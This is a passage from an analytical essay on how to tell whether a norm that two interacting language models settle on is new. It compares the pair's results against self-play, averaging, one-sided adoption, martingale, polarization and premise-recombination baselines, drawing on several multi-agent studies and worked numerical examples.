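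The second set would still not show that the rule reaches grade two of novelty. In the earlier example, A often proposed the rule when restarted from B's complaint. Two copies of A might never produce that complaint, because both favour an equal split and have little to argue about. A would then have a latent disposition to propose the rule, but self-play would almost never bring it out.

### When copies are a poor guide

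Two copies of A are likely to overlook the same options and accept the same bad arguments. They can also fail when partners have to do different things. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models by having copies of each play single-round games with one another without communicating. Each copy knew that the others were running the same model. The researchers scored each result against a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 0 meant doing as well as the equilibrium, 1 was the best possible joint result, and −1 was the worst.

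Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in two games that rewarded cooperation. But in games where both players gained by choosing different actions, several small open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. Copies with the same input have the same probabilities. If each picks the first of two actions with probability $p$, they choose differently with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

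If two copies of a model independently choose between two actions, each picking the first with probability $p$, they choose different actions with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is at most one half, and only 18% if $p = 0.9$. A strong preference therefore helps copies match but makes them less likely to take different roles. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that required different actions. Identical copies with identical inputs could not score that high, so it must have used some difference between the players, most likely the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2".

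The yielding rule also requires the two models to act differently, since one goes first while the other waits. If two copies of A both try to go first, or both keep giving way, one may never yield while the other goes ahead. They would then fail to reach the rule, even if A would readily follow it after one copy had yielded. Giving the copies different names and jobs would help, as would starting some runs on a day after one of them has yielded.

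A model's results with copies can also differ sharply from its results with others. In the Werewolves games of He and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 89% of games against other models but only 37% against villagers run by GPT-5-mini. The werewolves may have played the same way in both cases, because GPT-5-mini plays the villagers well. It cast 77% of its votes as a villager against a werewolf, while the four smallest models did no better than chance. Similarly, the share of runs in which A and its copy reach the yielding rule depends on what both of them do. The experimenter should therefore also compare A's individual moves, such as how often it yields with a copy and with B after the same three days.

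## Averaging and one-sided adoption as simpler explanations

Self-play shows where A and B each end up when paired with a copy of themselves. A mixed pair may end up somewhere else without producing anything new, because the two models may have only settled between their self-play results, or one may have adopted the other's rule. An experimenter has to rule out both of these simpler explanations, called null explanations, before calling a norm new.

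### Weighted averages

Suppose that A's and B's positions are numbers $x_A$ and $x_B$ on one scale. The averaging null predicts that the pair will end at some weighted mean of the two:

$$x = (1-\lambda)\,x_A + \lambda\,x_B, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

If A gives the more urgent task five hours and B gives it ten, every result from five to ten fits the null for some value of $\lambda$, so no result in that range can refute it. To get a sharper prediction, the experimenter has to estimate $\lambda$ from other data, such as how much A yielded to other partners.

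A model of opinion change that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974 shows where unequal weights could come from. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted mean of the group's opinions. With two models, let A give weight $a$ to B's latest position, and B give weight $b$ to A's:

$$x_A' = (1-a)\,x_A + a\,x_B, \qquad x_B' = (1-b)\,x_B + b\,x_A$$

Each round multiplies the gap between them by $1-a-b$, and they converge on a mean of their starting positions:

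$$\frac{b\,x_A + a\,x_B}{a+b}$$

If $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, A moves from 5 to 6.5 hours in the first round while B moves from 10 to 9.5, and they eventually agree on 8.75. If $b = 0$, B never moves and A eventually reaches 10. One-sided adoption is therefore the extreme case of averaging, with all the weight on one model. DeGroot's pair always agrees in the end, but Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added a pull towards each person's starting view, so two people can end up closer together without agreeing.

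When positions are measured on several scales, the null predicts a point on the straight line between the two starting positions, provided the weight is the same on every scale. A pair can end up off that line without inventing anything if A gives way on one scale and B on another. This recombines existing rules and needs its own test.

A badly chosen scale can hide a new rule. If the yielding rule gives all ten hours to whoever has first claim, the more urgent task gets ten hours on about half the days and none on the others. Its average is five hours, the same as under A's equal split. Someone who recorded only the average would conclude that B had adopted A's rule, so experimenters also need to record what each day's allocation depends on.

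Averaging over runs can also mislead. In 100 runs, A and B might agree on 7.5 hours every time, or they might settle on A's five hours in 50 runs and B's ten in the other 50. The mean is 7.5 hours in both cases, but the models never compromise in the second. The experimenter should classify each run separately and publish the whole distribution.

### Measuring who moved, and how far

Ko and Geiping turned these ideas into measurements on real conversations. They gave pairs of models 20 controversial topics, such as zoos, school uniforms and the four-day workweek. They instructed one model to support a view and the other to oppose it, and the models debated for 20 turns after a neutral opening. Seven models formed 17 mixed pairs, and each model also debated a copy of itself on the same topics.

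The researchers converted each model's final message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for that topic to reduce the effect of the subject being debated. Each debate gave two endpoints, one from each final message. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the models' endpoints in self-play, and let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be their endpoints when they debated each other. The vector from A's self-play endpoint to B's is $v = s_B - s_A$.

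The partnerward pull on A is the fraction of this line that A travelled:

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

It is 0 if A stayed level with its own self-play endpoint and 1 if A went as far as B's. The pair contraction is how much closer the two models ended up than their self-play endpoints were:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\lVert m_A - m_B\rVert}{\lVert s_A - s_B\rVert}$$

The off-axis drift is the part of A's movement that the line does not account for, divided by the line's length:

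$$\delta_A = \frac{\lVert (m_A - s_A) - \alpha_A v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The budget example shows how these work in two dimensions. Let the first number be the hours for the more urgent task, and the second be the extra hours a model gets today for having yielded yesterday. In self-play, A ends at $(5, 0)$ and B at $(10, 0)$, since neither takes yesterday into account. Together, A ends at $(7, 3)$ and B at $(8, 3)$. A has moved by $(2, 3)$ and the line is $(5, 0)$, so

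$$\alpha_A = \frac{2\times 5 + 3\times 0}{25} = 0.4, \qquad C = 1 - \frac{1}{5} = 0.8, \qquad \delta_A = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

B's pull and drift are the same by symmetry. The two models compromised on the first scale, and on the second they moved together to a position that neither had held. But the size of the drift depends on the units. If the experimenter measured the extra time in minutes and left the first scale in hours, A's drift would be 36.

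In the debates, the average contraction was 23.6%. It ranged from 68.0% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano to −1.3% for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended very slightly further apart than in self-play. Models usually moved towards their partners, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Partnerward pull | Off-axis drift | Drift expected from self-play | Excess drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.266 | 0.734 | 0.748 | −0.014 |
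| Qwen 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.773 | 0.667 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.442 | 0.773 | 0.650 | 0.123 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.517 | 0.888 | 0.876 | 0.013 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.540 | 0.869 | 0.679 | 0.190 |
| Nemotron | 0.588 | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.665 | 0.788 | 0.950 | −0.162 |

Claude Haiku moved least, and each of its five partners moved further towards it than it moved towards them, although the difference with Qwen was too small to be reliable. GPT-4.1 nano moved most, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so its figure may describe that pairing more than the model. The two pulls in that pairing differed by 0.364, so GPT-4o mini's was about 0.30. The two models therefore almost met along the line between their endpoints, about two-thirds of the way from GPT-4.1 nano's to GPT-4o mini's. DeGroot's model predicts this when one side gives the other about twice as much weight as it receives.

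Ko and Geiping also show how much the order of averaging matters. For their main figures, they measured each topic separately and then averaged the results. When they averaged the endpoints over topics first, the mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%, and in 7 of the 17 pairings a different model appeared to pull harder. Averaging first cancels differences that go in opposite directions, so 50 wins for each side would look like 100 compromises.

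### What off-axis drift can show

The drift figures seem to count heavily against the averaging null. A typical model ended about 0.8 of the line's length away from the line, further than most models travelled along it. This may look like a sign that the pairs had found something new.

But random variation produces the same result. If a model debates the same partner twice, its final messages will differ, and in 384 dimensions nearly all of that difference will be off the line. A displacement that is equally likely in every direction typically has only about $1/\sqrt{384}$, or 5%, of its length along any particular line. The drift also can't be negative, so noise adds to it rather than canceling out.

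Ko and Geiping corrected for this in an appendix to the paper. For each pair and topic, they kept the same line but replaced the model's mixed endpoint with one from its self-play on another topic, and measured the drift again. It averaged 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real debates. The ordinary scatter of self-play is therefore enough to produce about 92% of the drift. The remaining 0.065 is statistically reliable but small, and comes mainly from Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. Grok, Nemotron and Claude Haiku drifted about as far as expected, and GPT-4.1 nano drifted less.

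This correction is probably too strict, so the true excess could be larger than 0.065. Self-play on another topic varies because of both chance and the change of topic, and subtracting the average for each topic removes only part of the topic's influence. A real debate differs from its own baseline only because of chance and the partner. A better baseline would be the drift between repeated self-play runs on the same topic. The researchers did repeat some self-play debates with three random seeds, and the endpoints were in comparable regions, but they did not use these repeats to correct the drift.

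Noise also biases the pull, and the correction does not remove this bias. Suppose A and B were copies of one model and ignored each other. Then $s_A$, $s_B$ and $m_A$ would be three random draws from the same distribution of endpoints. Exchanging $s_A$ and $s_B$ turns a pull of $\alpha$ into $1-\alpha$, so by symmetry the average pull would be 0.5, even with no influence between the models. The bias is smaller when the models differ, but it doesn't disappear, because random variation in where A's self-play run ended affects both the starting point of A's movement and the direction of the line. If endpoints varied about as much between runs as they do between topics, the bias here would be around 0.3, as large as Claude Haiku's whole pull.

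The differences between models are harder to explain away. Claude Haiku's self-play endpoints varied about four times as much across topics as Gemini Flash's did, which should have given Haiku the larger bias, yet its pull was half as large as Flash's. The results also include one pairing in both orders, and Qwen 3.5 pulled Grok 4.1 harder than Grok pulled it each time, by 0.23 and 0.26.

Contraction avoids this bias because each endpoint enters the formula only once, but the two mixed endpoints come from the same conversation, while the two self-play endpoints come from separate ones. Two models that are both discussing emergency calls in turn 20 of a debate about phones in schools will write similar messages even if neither has conceded anything. To see how much of the 23.6% comes from sharing a conversation, one could measure how much closer two copies of the same model end up within one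 self-play debate than in two separate debates on the same topic.

### A shared style is not a norm

Even a large excess drift would not show that a pair had a new norm, because an embedding reflects tone, format and vocabulary as well as what a model proposes. To find out what had changed, Ko and Geiping had another model score each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku habitually comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with it than in self-play. In some pairings they also adopted its use of bold type and its talk of ending the conversation. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners more flattering. In a debate on school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini stopped arguing and exchanged compliments in nearly fixed phrases.

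The models' opinions changed differently. After every turn, each model rated from 1 to 5 how much it agreed with statements about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move towards neutral whichever side they were told to argue, and GPT models told to oppose a view sometimes came to support it. Grok's messages grew more like its opponents', but its stance stayed far from theirs. A and B could likewise write in the same friendly, well-organised style on day ten and still disagree about who gets the hours.

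Measuring the rule itself is therefore safer than measuring the text. For A and B, the experimenter could record the hours each model claims under a fixed set of conditions, such as who yielded yesterday and whose task is more urgent. The experimenter would run each self-play pairing many times on the same problem, measure how much the results scatter, and count a mixed result as off the line only if it lies outside that scatter.

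### When one model's choice takes over

A group can't settle on an average when there is nothing between the options, as with two arbitrary names. Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used such names to test which model prevails in a mixed group. They put 24 agents in a naming game, eight from each of three models in the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. The options were three meaningless five-letter strings. Each agent could see the last 20 labels it had heard. At the start, the researchers filled this memory with a different label for each model, so all the Opus agents remembered one string and all the Sonnet agents another. At each step, a random speaker said a label and a random listener added it to its memory. The instructions didn't mention a reward or a goal of agreement.

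In all seven families, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. The researchers also ran groups with two labels, combining twelve agents from a stronger model with twelve from a weaker one. The stronger model's label won 67% of runs for GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% for Claude and 83% for Qwen 3.5. When the researchers mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of runs, not far from the one-third expected by chance.

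This is one-sided adoption, but an experimenter could mistake it for compromise in two ways. The first is by averaging over runs. With Claude models, groups settled on Opus 5's label in 39 of 48 runs and on Haiku 4.5's in the other nine. Scoring Opus's label as 1 and Haiku's as 0 gives a mean of 0.81, which looks like a compromise that favours Opus, though every group ended with a single label.

The other mistake is to measure too early. In the runs that the paper plots, the agents of all three models, including the strongest, first moved towards an even mixture of labels and formed a cluster there. Only later did they move together to the strongest model's label. Anyone who stopped measuring at the mixture would have reported that the models had settled on a compromise. Replacing an agent's whole memory takes about 20 rounds of 24 steps, and until then it may still contain labels that the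 researchers put there. Longer memories and larger groups delayed agreement.

The paper's explanation for why the mixture doesn't last is that the models exaggerate the majority in their memory. With two labels, let $m$ be the share of one of them in an agent's memory and $x$ the probability that the agent says it. The researchers write

$$x = m + w\,m(1-m)(2m-1)$$

where $w$, the assertion strength, measures how much the model exaggerates. If 60% of its memory is one label, an agent with $w = 0$ says that label 60% of the time, so only chance moves the group. An agent with $w = 3.44$, the estimate for the largest Gemma model, says it 77% of the time. Any small majority then tends to grow until one label is left. In the three open-weight families, $w$ was higher in larger models, so their agents kept repeating their own label more consistently while others were giving theirs up.

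The researchers estimated $w$ from the same runs whose outcomes it is meant to explain, and they say this tests consistency, not prediction. In the closed families, the same method could not separate the large models from the medium ones. The models also don't exchange arguments in the game, and influence in conversation may depend on other things. Claude Haiku 4.5's label usually lost to Opus 5's in the game, but in Ko and Geiping's debates Haiku resisted its partners the most, although it did not face Opus there.

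A pair is much smaller than these groups, but the pattern may not need many agents. With one agent from each of three Gemma models, the agents still settled on the largest model's label in 50% of runs when they remembered six labels and 72% when they remembered 40. An experimenter who finds A and B mixing both models' rules on day four should therefore let them continue, because by day ten they may be following only B's.

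### Average belief as a martingale

The nulls so far concern where the models end up. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a null for how belief in an answer should change during a discussion that itself favours no answer. In its model, each agent has a number for every possible answer, which works like a count of the evidence for that answer. The agent gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

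If all the agents start with the same counts and see all the answers, the probability $p_t$ that an agent gives a particular answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1} \mid \text{all rounds up to } t\,] = p_t$$

The researchers compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls in any one urn can drift far in either direction, but the average share over many urns stays at its starting value. A single run in which two models become much more confident of a rule is therefore no evidence that their conversation favoured it.

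Two different models don't start with the same counts, so the result does not apply to each of them separately. If their counts have the same total, $S$, then A's expected belief after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_A'] = p_A + \frac{p_B - p_A}{S+2}$$

and B's moves towards A's by the same amount. Their average belief is still a martingale. This is one step of DeGroot's model with equal weights, except that it holds on average and not in every run.

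With unequal totals, even the average of the two models' expected beliefs can change. Suppose A gives an answer with probability 0.2 and has a total count of 8, while B gives it with probability 0.8 and has a total of 38. After one round, A's expected belief is 0.26 and B's is 0.785, so their average has risen from 0.5 to about 0.52. It rose because B had more evidence behind its belief and moved less, not because the discussion favoured B's answer.

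Choi and colleagues tested the idea on five copies of one model that answered questions and then discussed them for several rounds. The accuracy of individual copies often stayed flat, as the theory predicts. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 80.2% on medical questions in both the first and fifth rounds. But discussion pulled the copies towards wrong answers in formal logic, where accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%, and in school mathematics, where it fell from 77.4% to 72.9%. On most tests, a majority vote before any discussion did as well as discussion, which suggests that much of the benefit people credit to debate comes from counting independent answers.

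Suppose A and B each start out 1% likely to propose the yielding rule, and their beliefs have the same total count. Under this null, the expected value of their average belief should still be 1% at the end. By a standard inequality for martingales, the chance that the average ever reaches 70% is at most $0.01/0.7$, or about 1.4%. If 70 runs in 100 ended with both models strongly committed to the rule, chance and mutual imitation of this kind could not explain it.

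Rejecting the null would still show little about whether a norm is new. The null assumes a fixed list of answers and counts each answer as one vote, regardless of the arguments for it. A model would violate it just by accepting good suggestions more readily than bad ones, or by exaggerating majorities. If A proposes a sensible way to end a dispute and B agrees, belief in that rule rises far above its starting value, but A might have proposed the same rule to any partner.

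### Groups that match their average, or their best member

When an experiment records only how well a mixed group performs, averaging instead means that the group scores somewhere between the groups made up of a single model. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, had models play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Out of a maximum of 25 points, teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini scored in between.

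The researchers call this preliminary evidence that mixed teams interpolate between their members, since they tested only one pair of models. Each model's weight may not simply match its share of the players. When Grok took a fifth of the turns, the score rose by about 1.7 points, but a fifth of the average gap between the two models would be 0.7. The gap in five-player teams may have been larger than average, though.

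A team can get a score in between without playing by a rule in between, because one good player can prevent a few mistakes while everyone keeps their own way of giving hints. Scores can also fall outside the range for reasons unrelated to invention. Specialised Hanabi programs trained by reinforcement learning scored about 24 with copies of themselves but much less with unfamiliar partners. In the terms used for A and B, that looks like a stalemate, in which each player's private conventions make its hints hard for the other to read.

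Other tasks give no reason to expect an average. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) tested whether groups of models would coin new Korean words. Four copies of a model played members of an online community over twelve episodes, with no instruction to invent a word. Afterwards, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged for the thing the group was discussing, and counted a word as formed if at least two copies gave the same one. Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol formed a word in every session, while groups of Qwen2.5 7B never formed one.

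A group containing both models could plausibly form a word in every session, because one inventive member and one willing imitator are enough to meet the criterion. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called tasks like this disjunctive, meaning that a group can do as well as its best member. Averaging would instead predict that such groups form a word in some sessions and not in others. A mixed group that matched GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect rate would be far from the average of its members, but the words might still all come from one of them.

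Here too, the baseline has to come from groups of copies rather than a single model. When Kim and colleagues asked a single model to combine the parts of a word, it abbreviated in 12% of cases, for instance by keeping one syllable from each of several words. Groups of copies did so in 32%. Part of the increase came from the instructions, which listed ways of forming Korean words. When the list included only ways of shortening, the groups' rate was 44%.

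The result for A and B should therefore be compared with a "best member" null as well as the averaging null. In the second set of invented self-play results, neither null explains the mixed pair's 70% rate, because even the better model reached the yielding rule in only 4% of runs with a copy of itself.

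## Rules outside the starting range that are still not new

A rule may contain nothing new even if it is neither an average of A's and B's rules nor a copy of one of them. Two models that lean the same way can push each other further in that direction, and two that disagree can combine parts of their positions into a rule both had rejected. In either case, the pair ends up outside the range of its starting positions.

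### Pushing a shared leaning further

Stoner (1961), in *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*, a master's thesis at MIT, found that groups made riskier decisions than individuals, although earlier research had suggested that groups were more moderate. In the kind of problem he used, an engineer could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail, and people chose the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the move. Groups accepted a lower chance of success than their members had accepted on average when deciding alone.

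In *Diffusion of Responsibility and Level of Risk Taking in Groups* (1963), Wallach, Kogan and Bem repeated the comparison with real money. Students chose how hard an exam question to answer. The easiest, which 10% of people failed, paid 17 cents, and the hardest, which 90% failed, paid $1.50. Every choice was worth about 15 cents on average, so nobody could expect to earn more by taking risks. Male students still took more risk when three of them had to discuss the choice and agree on it.

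In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed that the effect extends beyond risk. Their participants rated statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans on a scale from −3 to +3. According to a review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), *Group-Induced Extremization*, discussion moved the average for de Gaulle from 0.90 to 1.18 and the average for Americans from −0.61 to −1.09. Each attitude moved further in the direction it already leaned, which psychologists call group polarization.

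A group's average can become more extreme without anyone leaving the starting range. In an example from Lamm and colleagues, four people start at +5, +2, +1 and −2, and the last one moves to 0. The average rises from 1.5 to 2 because the minority has moved towards the majority. They think this explains much of the evidence, but it can't explain a shift in a pair, which has no majority. If A and B both end up beyond both starting points, a likelier cause is that each heard new arguments for the side it already favoured. In one experiment they review, 76% of the arguments supported the side most people had preferred, and individual positions became more extreme.

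The evidence from language models is mixed. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had copies of a model choose between two neutral symbols, see one another's choices and choose again. Okawa also raised the probability of one symbol slightly, to give every copy the same small bias. When the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was low, even weak biases grew into near-unanimous agreement. A standard equation from physics describes the process. If $m_t$ is the average choice in round $t$, with the symbols scored as −1 and +1, then

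$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left[\beta\,(J m_t + h)\right]$$

where $h$ is the bias, $J$ is how strongly each copy conforms, and $\beta$ is larger when choices are less random. With $\beta h = 0.05$ and $\beta J = 1.5$, a group that starts evenly split has 52.5% on the favoured symbol after one round and eventually about 94%. With $\beta J = 0.5$, it stops at about 55%. Reversing the sign of $h$ reverses the outcome, so conformity determines how far the group goes and the shared bias determines the direction. Groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek models reached weaker agreement than groups of copies, which suggests that the effect may be smaller for A and B than for two copies of either.

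Other experiments found no polarization. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave copies of Llama-3.3-70B risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking personas. The agents chose places to forage, from 1 (safest) to 9 (riskiest), first alone and then in pairs. Each pair's location was the midpoint of the two agents' choices.

| Pair | Average of the two personas alone | Joint location |
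|---|---|---|
| Risky with risky | 7.18 | 7.07 |
| Risky with neutral | 5.82 | 5.98 |
| Risky with averse | 5.15 | 5.86 |
| Averse with neutral | 3.78 | 4.30 |

The two risk-seekers did not push each other to take more risk. The mixed pairs all took more risk than their average member, the result Stoner reported, but each pair's risk level stayed between those of its two members. A shift away from the average is therefore much weaker evidence of a new norm than a result outside the range. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, likewise found that instructions meant to cause polarization could increase discussion without making a group's opinions more extreme.

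### Comparing the shift with the lean

To test for extrapolation, an experimenter needs a neutral point $n$ on the scale. The pair's lean is the distance from that point to the average of the starting positions, and its shift is the distance from that average to the final position:

$$\ell = \frac{x_A+x_B}{2} - n, \qquad d = x_{\text{pair}} - \frac{x_A+x_B}{2}$$

If the lean and the shift have the same sign, the pair has moved further in the direction it already leaned. Suppose A gives the urgent task six of the ten hours, B gives it seven, and five is neutral. Their average is 6.5, so the lean is 1.5. If they agree on nine, the shift is 2.5. Both models already gave the urgent task more time, and only the amount has changed. If they agree on three, the shift is −3.5, which extrapolation can't explain.

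The signs of the agents' positions matter. *Towards Simulating Social Influence Dynamics with LLM-based Multi-agents* (2025) measures polarization as the agents' average distance from neutral, regardless of side. A group that moved from +1 to −2 would count as more polarized on that index, although it had reversed its position.

When there are several scales, $\ell$ and $d$ are vectors, and the cosine of the angle between them replaces the comparison of signs:

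$$\cos\theta = \frac{\ell\cdot d}{\lVert \ell\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

A cosine near 1 indicates extrapolation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, A and B differed only in the hours they gave the urgent task, but together they also began to reward whoever had yielded the day before. Their lean was $(2.5, 0)$ and their shift was $(0, 3)$, so the cosine is 0, which means a shared leaning did not produce the yielding rule.

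On a single scale, a random shift matches the lean half the time, so one match means little. Over 20 unrelated issues, 15 or more matches would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Agents may also drift without a partner. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the median Claude Opus 5 agent moved 0.53 units from its assigned opinion during discussion and 0.22 units when it saw only its own history. GPT-4.1 agents moved less with discussion (0.19) than without it (0.28). This test therefore needs a solo condition of equal length too.

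A stronger test is to compare groups that start with opposite leans, which also avoids having to decide what is neutral. In a 1970 experiment on racial attitudes that Lamm and colleagues review, David Myers and George Bishop formed separate groups of more and less prejudiced people. On a scale from −9 to +9, the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01 after discussion, and the less prejudiced groups moved from 2.94 to 3.41. *The Empty Chair* (2025) recounts that liberals and conservatives in Colorado also moved in opposite directions after discussing politics, but it cites later work in which well-structured discussion made like-minded groups more moderate. If pairs of models that lean one way and pairs that lean the other all shift in the same direction, something other than polarization is causing the shift. Without this test, one can't tell whether polarization or something else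 made copies of a model more willing to accept harm for the greater good.

An extrapolated rule can have consequences that neither model's own rule had. If A and B went from seven hours to ten, the less urgent task would never run. That could matter a great deal to whoever needed the task done, but it would still be the same kind of rule.

### A conclusion that both models had rejected

Disagreement can also take a pair outside its starting range. Suppose A and B are considering whether to borrow hours from the next day whenever they are busy. Each thinks this makes sense only if the next day usually has hours to spare ($p$) and the budget's owner permits borrowing ($q$). A accepts $p$ and rejects $q$, while B rejects $p$ and accepts $q$. Both therefore reject "$p$ and $q$", so both reject the borrowing rule.

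They then talk. B shows A the permission, and A shows B the timetable. Both models now accept both premises, and they start to borrow hours. Averaging the models' initial views of the rule could not have predicted this, because both views were "no".

Christian List and Philip Pettit studied problems of this kind in their 2002 work on judgment aggregation, the theory of how a group can form consistent judgments from those of its members. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both conditions, another accepts only the contract, and a third accepts only the breach. Each condition has majority support, but two of the three judges reject liability. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can always produce complete and consistent group judgments if it must allow every combination of consistent individual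 views, weigh everyone equally and treat all propositions alike.

A and B avoid the contradiction by giving up the last requirement. They accept a premise if either of them accepted it, but they deduce the conclusion instead of applying the same rule to it. If they had first asked whether to borrow, they would have agreed at once that they should not, and the conversation might have ended there. So whether the rule appears can depend on the order in which they take up the questions.

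There is a good case that the borrowing rule is not new, because each model already accepted the inference and lacked only one fact. An experimenter could tell a fresh copy of A that borrowing is permitted and see whether it proposes the rule. If it does in 80 of 100 runs, the rule fails grade two of novelty, because the added fact doesn't reveal the rule.

On the other hand, both models had considered the rule and rejected it, so it seems odd to say that either held it. If a rule counted as already held whenever it followed from two parties' combined beliefs, nobody could discover anything by putting facts together. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome to abnormally viscous blood, while others reported that fish oil made blood less viscous. His suggestion that fish oil might help was a discovery, even though both findings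 had already been published.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different grades. The borrowing rule reaches grade one because neither model follows it alone, and it may be very useful. However, it is weak evidence that the interaction did more than pass on information. Chance also produces such rules fairly often. If a coin toss decided which model's view prevailed on each premise, the pair would accept both premises in a quarter of runs. A rate of 90% would need an explanation, but it might simply be that both models accept documented facts, and an experimenter can check separately whether they do.

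### When the verdict is that everyone is at fault

The debates in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* contain many possible cases of this kind. The study used the 1,000 dilemmas that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated them in pairs. The models could choose from five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, nobody is, or there is not enough information. Both models answered at the same time, and if they disagreed, each read the other's reasons and answered again, for up to four rounds. They were instructed to put the correct verdict ahead of agreement.

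| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

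When one model blames only the poster and the other blames only the other party, "everyone is at fault" is another two-premise case rather than a compromise halfway between them. The models disagree about whether each person is at fault. If each accepts the other's accusation, they conclude that everyone is at fault, and if each accepts the other's defence, they conclude that nobody is. Both verdicts can therefore differ from what either model said at first, even though every judgment in them came from one of the two.

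Two models can agree on a verdict that neither gave first only if both changed their verdicts, so the number of changes limits how often this can have happened. GPT changed its verdict in six debates with Gemini, so at most six of their 290 later agreements, or 2%, could be on a verdict that neither gave first. For Claude and GPT, the limit is 31 of 245, or 13%. In both pairings, most later agreements came from one model adopting the other's verdict.

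At most half of the debates between Claude and Gemini, by contrast, began with a disagreement, yet their two rates of change add up to 67.4% of all dilemmas. Both models must therefore have changed their verdicts in at least 17% of dilemmas. Not all of these debates ended in a third verdict, because two models that answer at the same time can swap positions. But Claude's most common change was from blaming only the other party to blaming everyone (12.8% of cases), and Gemini's was from blaming only the poster to blaming everyone (20.2%). These percentages apparently count only debates that began with a disagreement, so the two changes could have occurred together in at most 12.8% of those debates.

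Even then, the verdict would have been familiar, because the researchers had put it on the list and all three models used it when judging alone. Gemini blamed everyone in about 25% of dilemmas when it judged them alone, but in only 6% to 7% in the first round of a debate. Its first verdict in a debate matched its solo verdict on the same dilemma only about 54% of the time. When Gemini moved to "everyone" during a debate, it may often have been returning to its solo verdict. An experimenter who took its first message as its starting position would mistake that return for a change Claude had caused.

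### Tracing a rule clause by clause

The experimenter can test for extremity numerically, but testing for recombination requires splitting the rule into clauses that a model could follow or break separately. If the clauses are too small, all of them will have a source, since every word does, but if the whole rule counts as one clause, almost any combination will look new.

The next step is to find where each clause first appears, in any wording, and to look for an earlier source. The source could be either model's solo or self-play runs, the instructions, or a third party such as a mediator. Speaking order also matters. When Claude and GPT gave their verdicts in turn, nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round if Claude went first, compared with about 40% if GPT did. GPT's first verdict after hearing Claude is therefore not a record of what GPT thought before.

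*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* includes a simple version of such tracing. It calls a value inherited if a model did not invoke it in the first round but its partner did, and the model then invoked it after changing its verdict. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT's emphasis on personal liberty. However, the judge that identified the values was another model, and its labels varied. When it labelled the same messages twice, on average only 64% of all the values it found appeared both times. A value may therefore seem to arrive late because the judge missed it earlier, so several judges should search the early messages for every clause.

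The combination of clauses also needs a source. The experimenter can give fresh copies of A and B the separate clauses, in random order, and ask for a rule that respects all of them. If either model usually produces the pair's rule, the combination is ordinary. The claim of novelty rests on the combination if neither model usually produces that rule, and on any clause that has no earlier source.

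For the yielding rule, an invented trace might look like this:

| Part of the rule | First appearance | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| One model gets all ten hours on a given day | B, day one | B's rule when alone |
| Neither model should get more than the other | A, day one | A's equal split when alone |
| Whoever gives way has first claim the next day | A, day six | None found |

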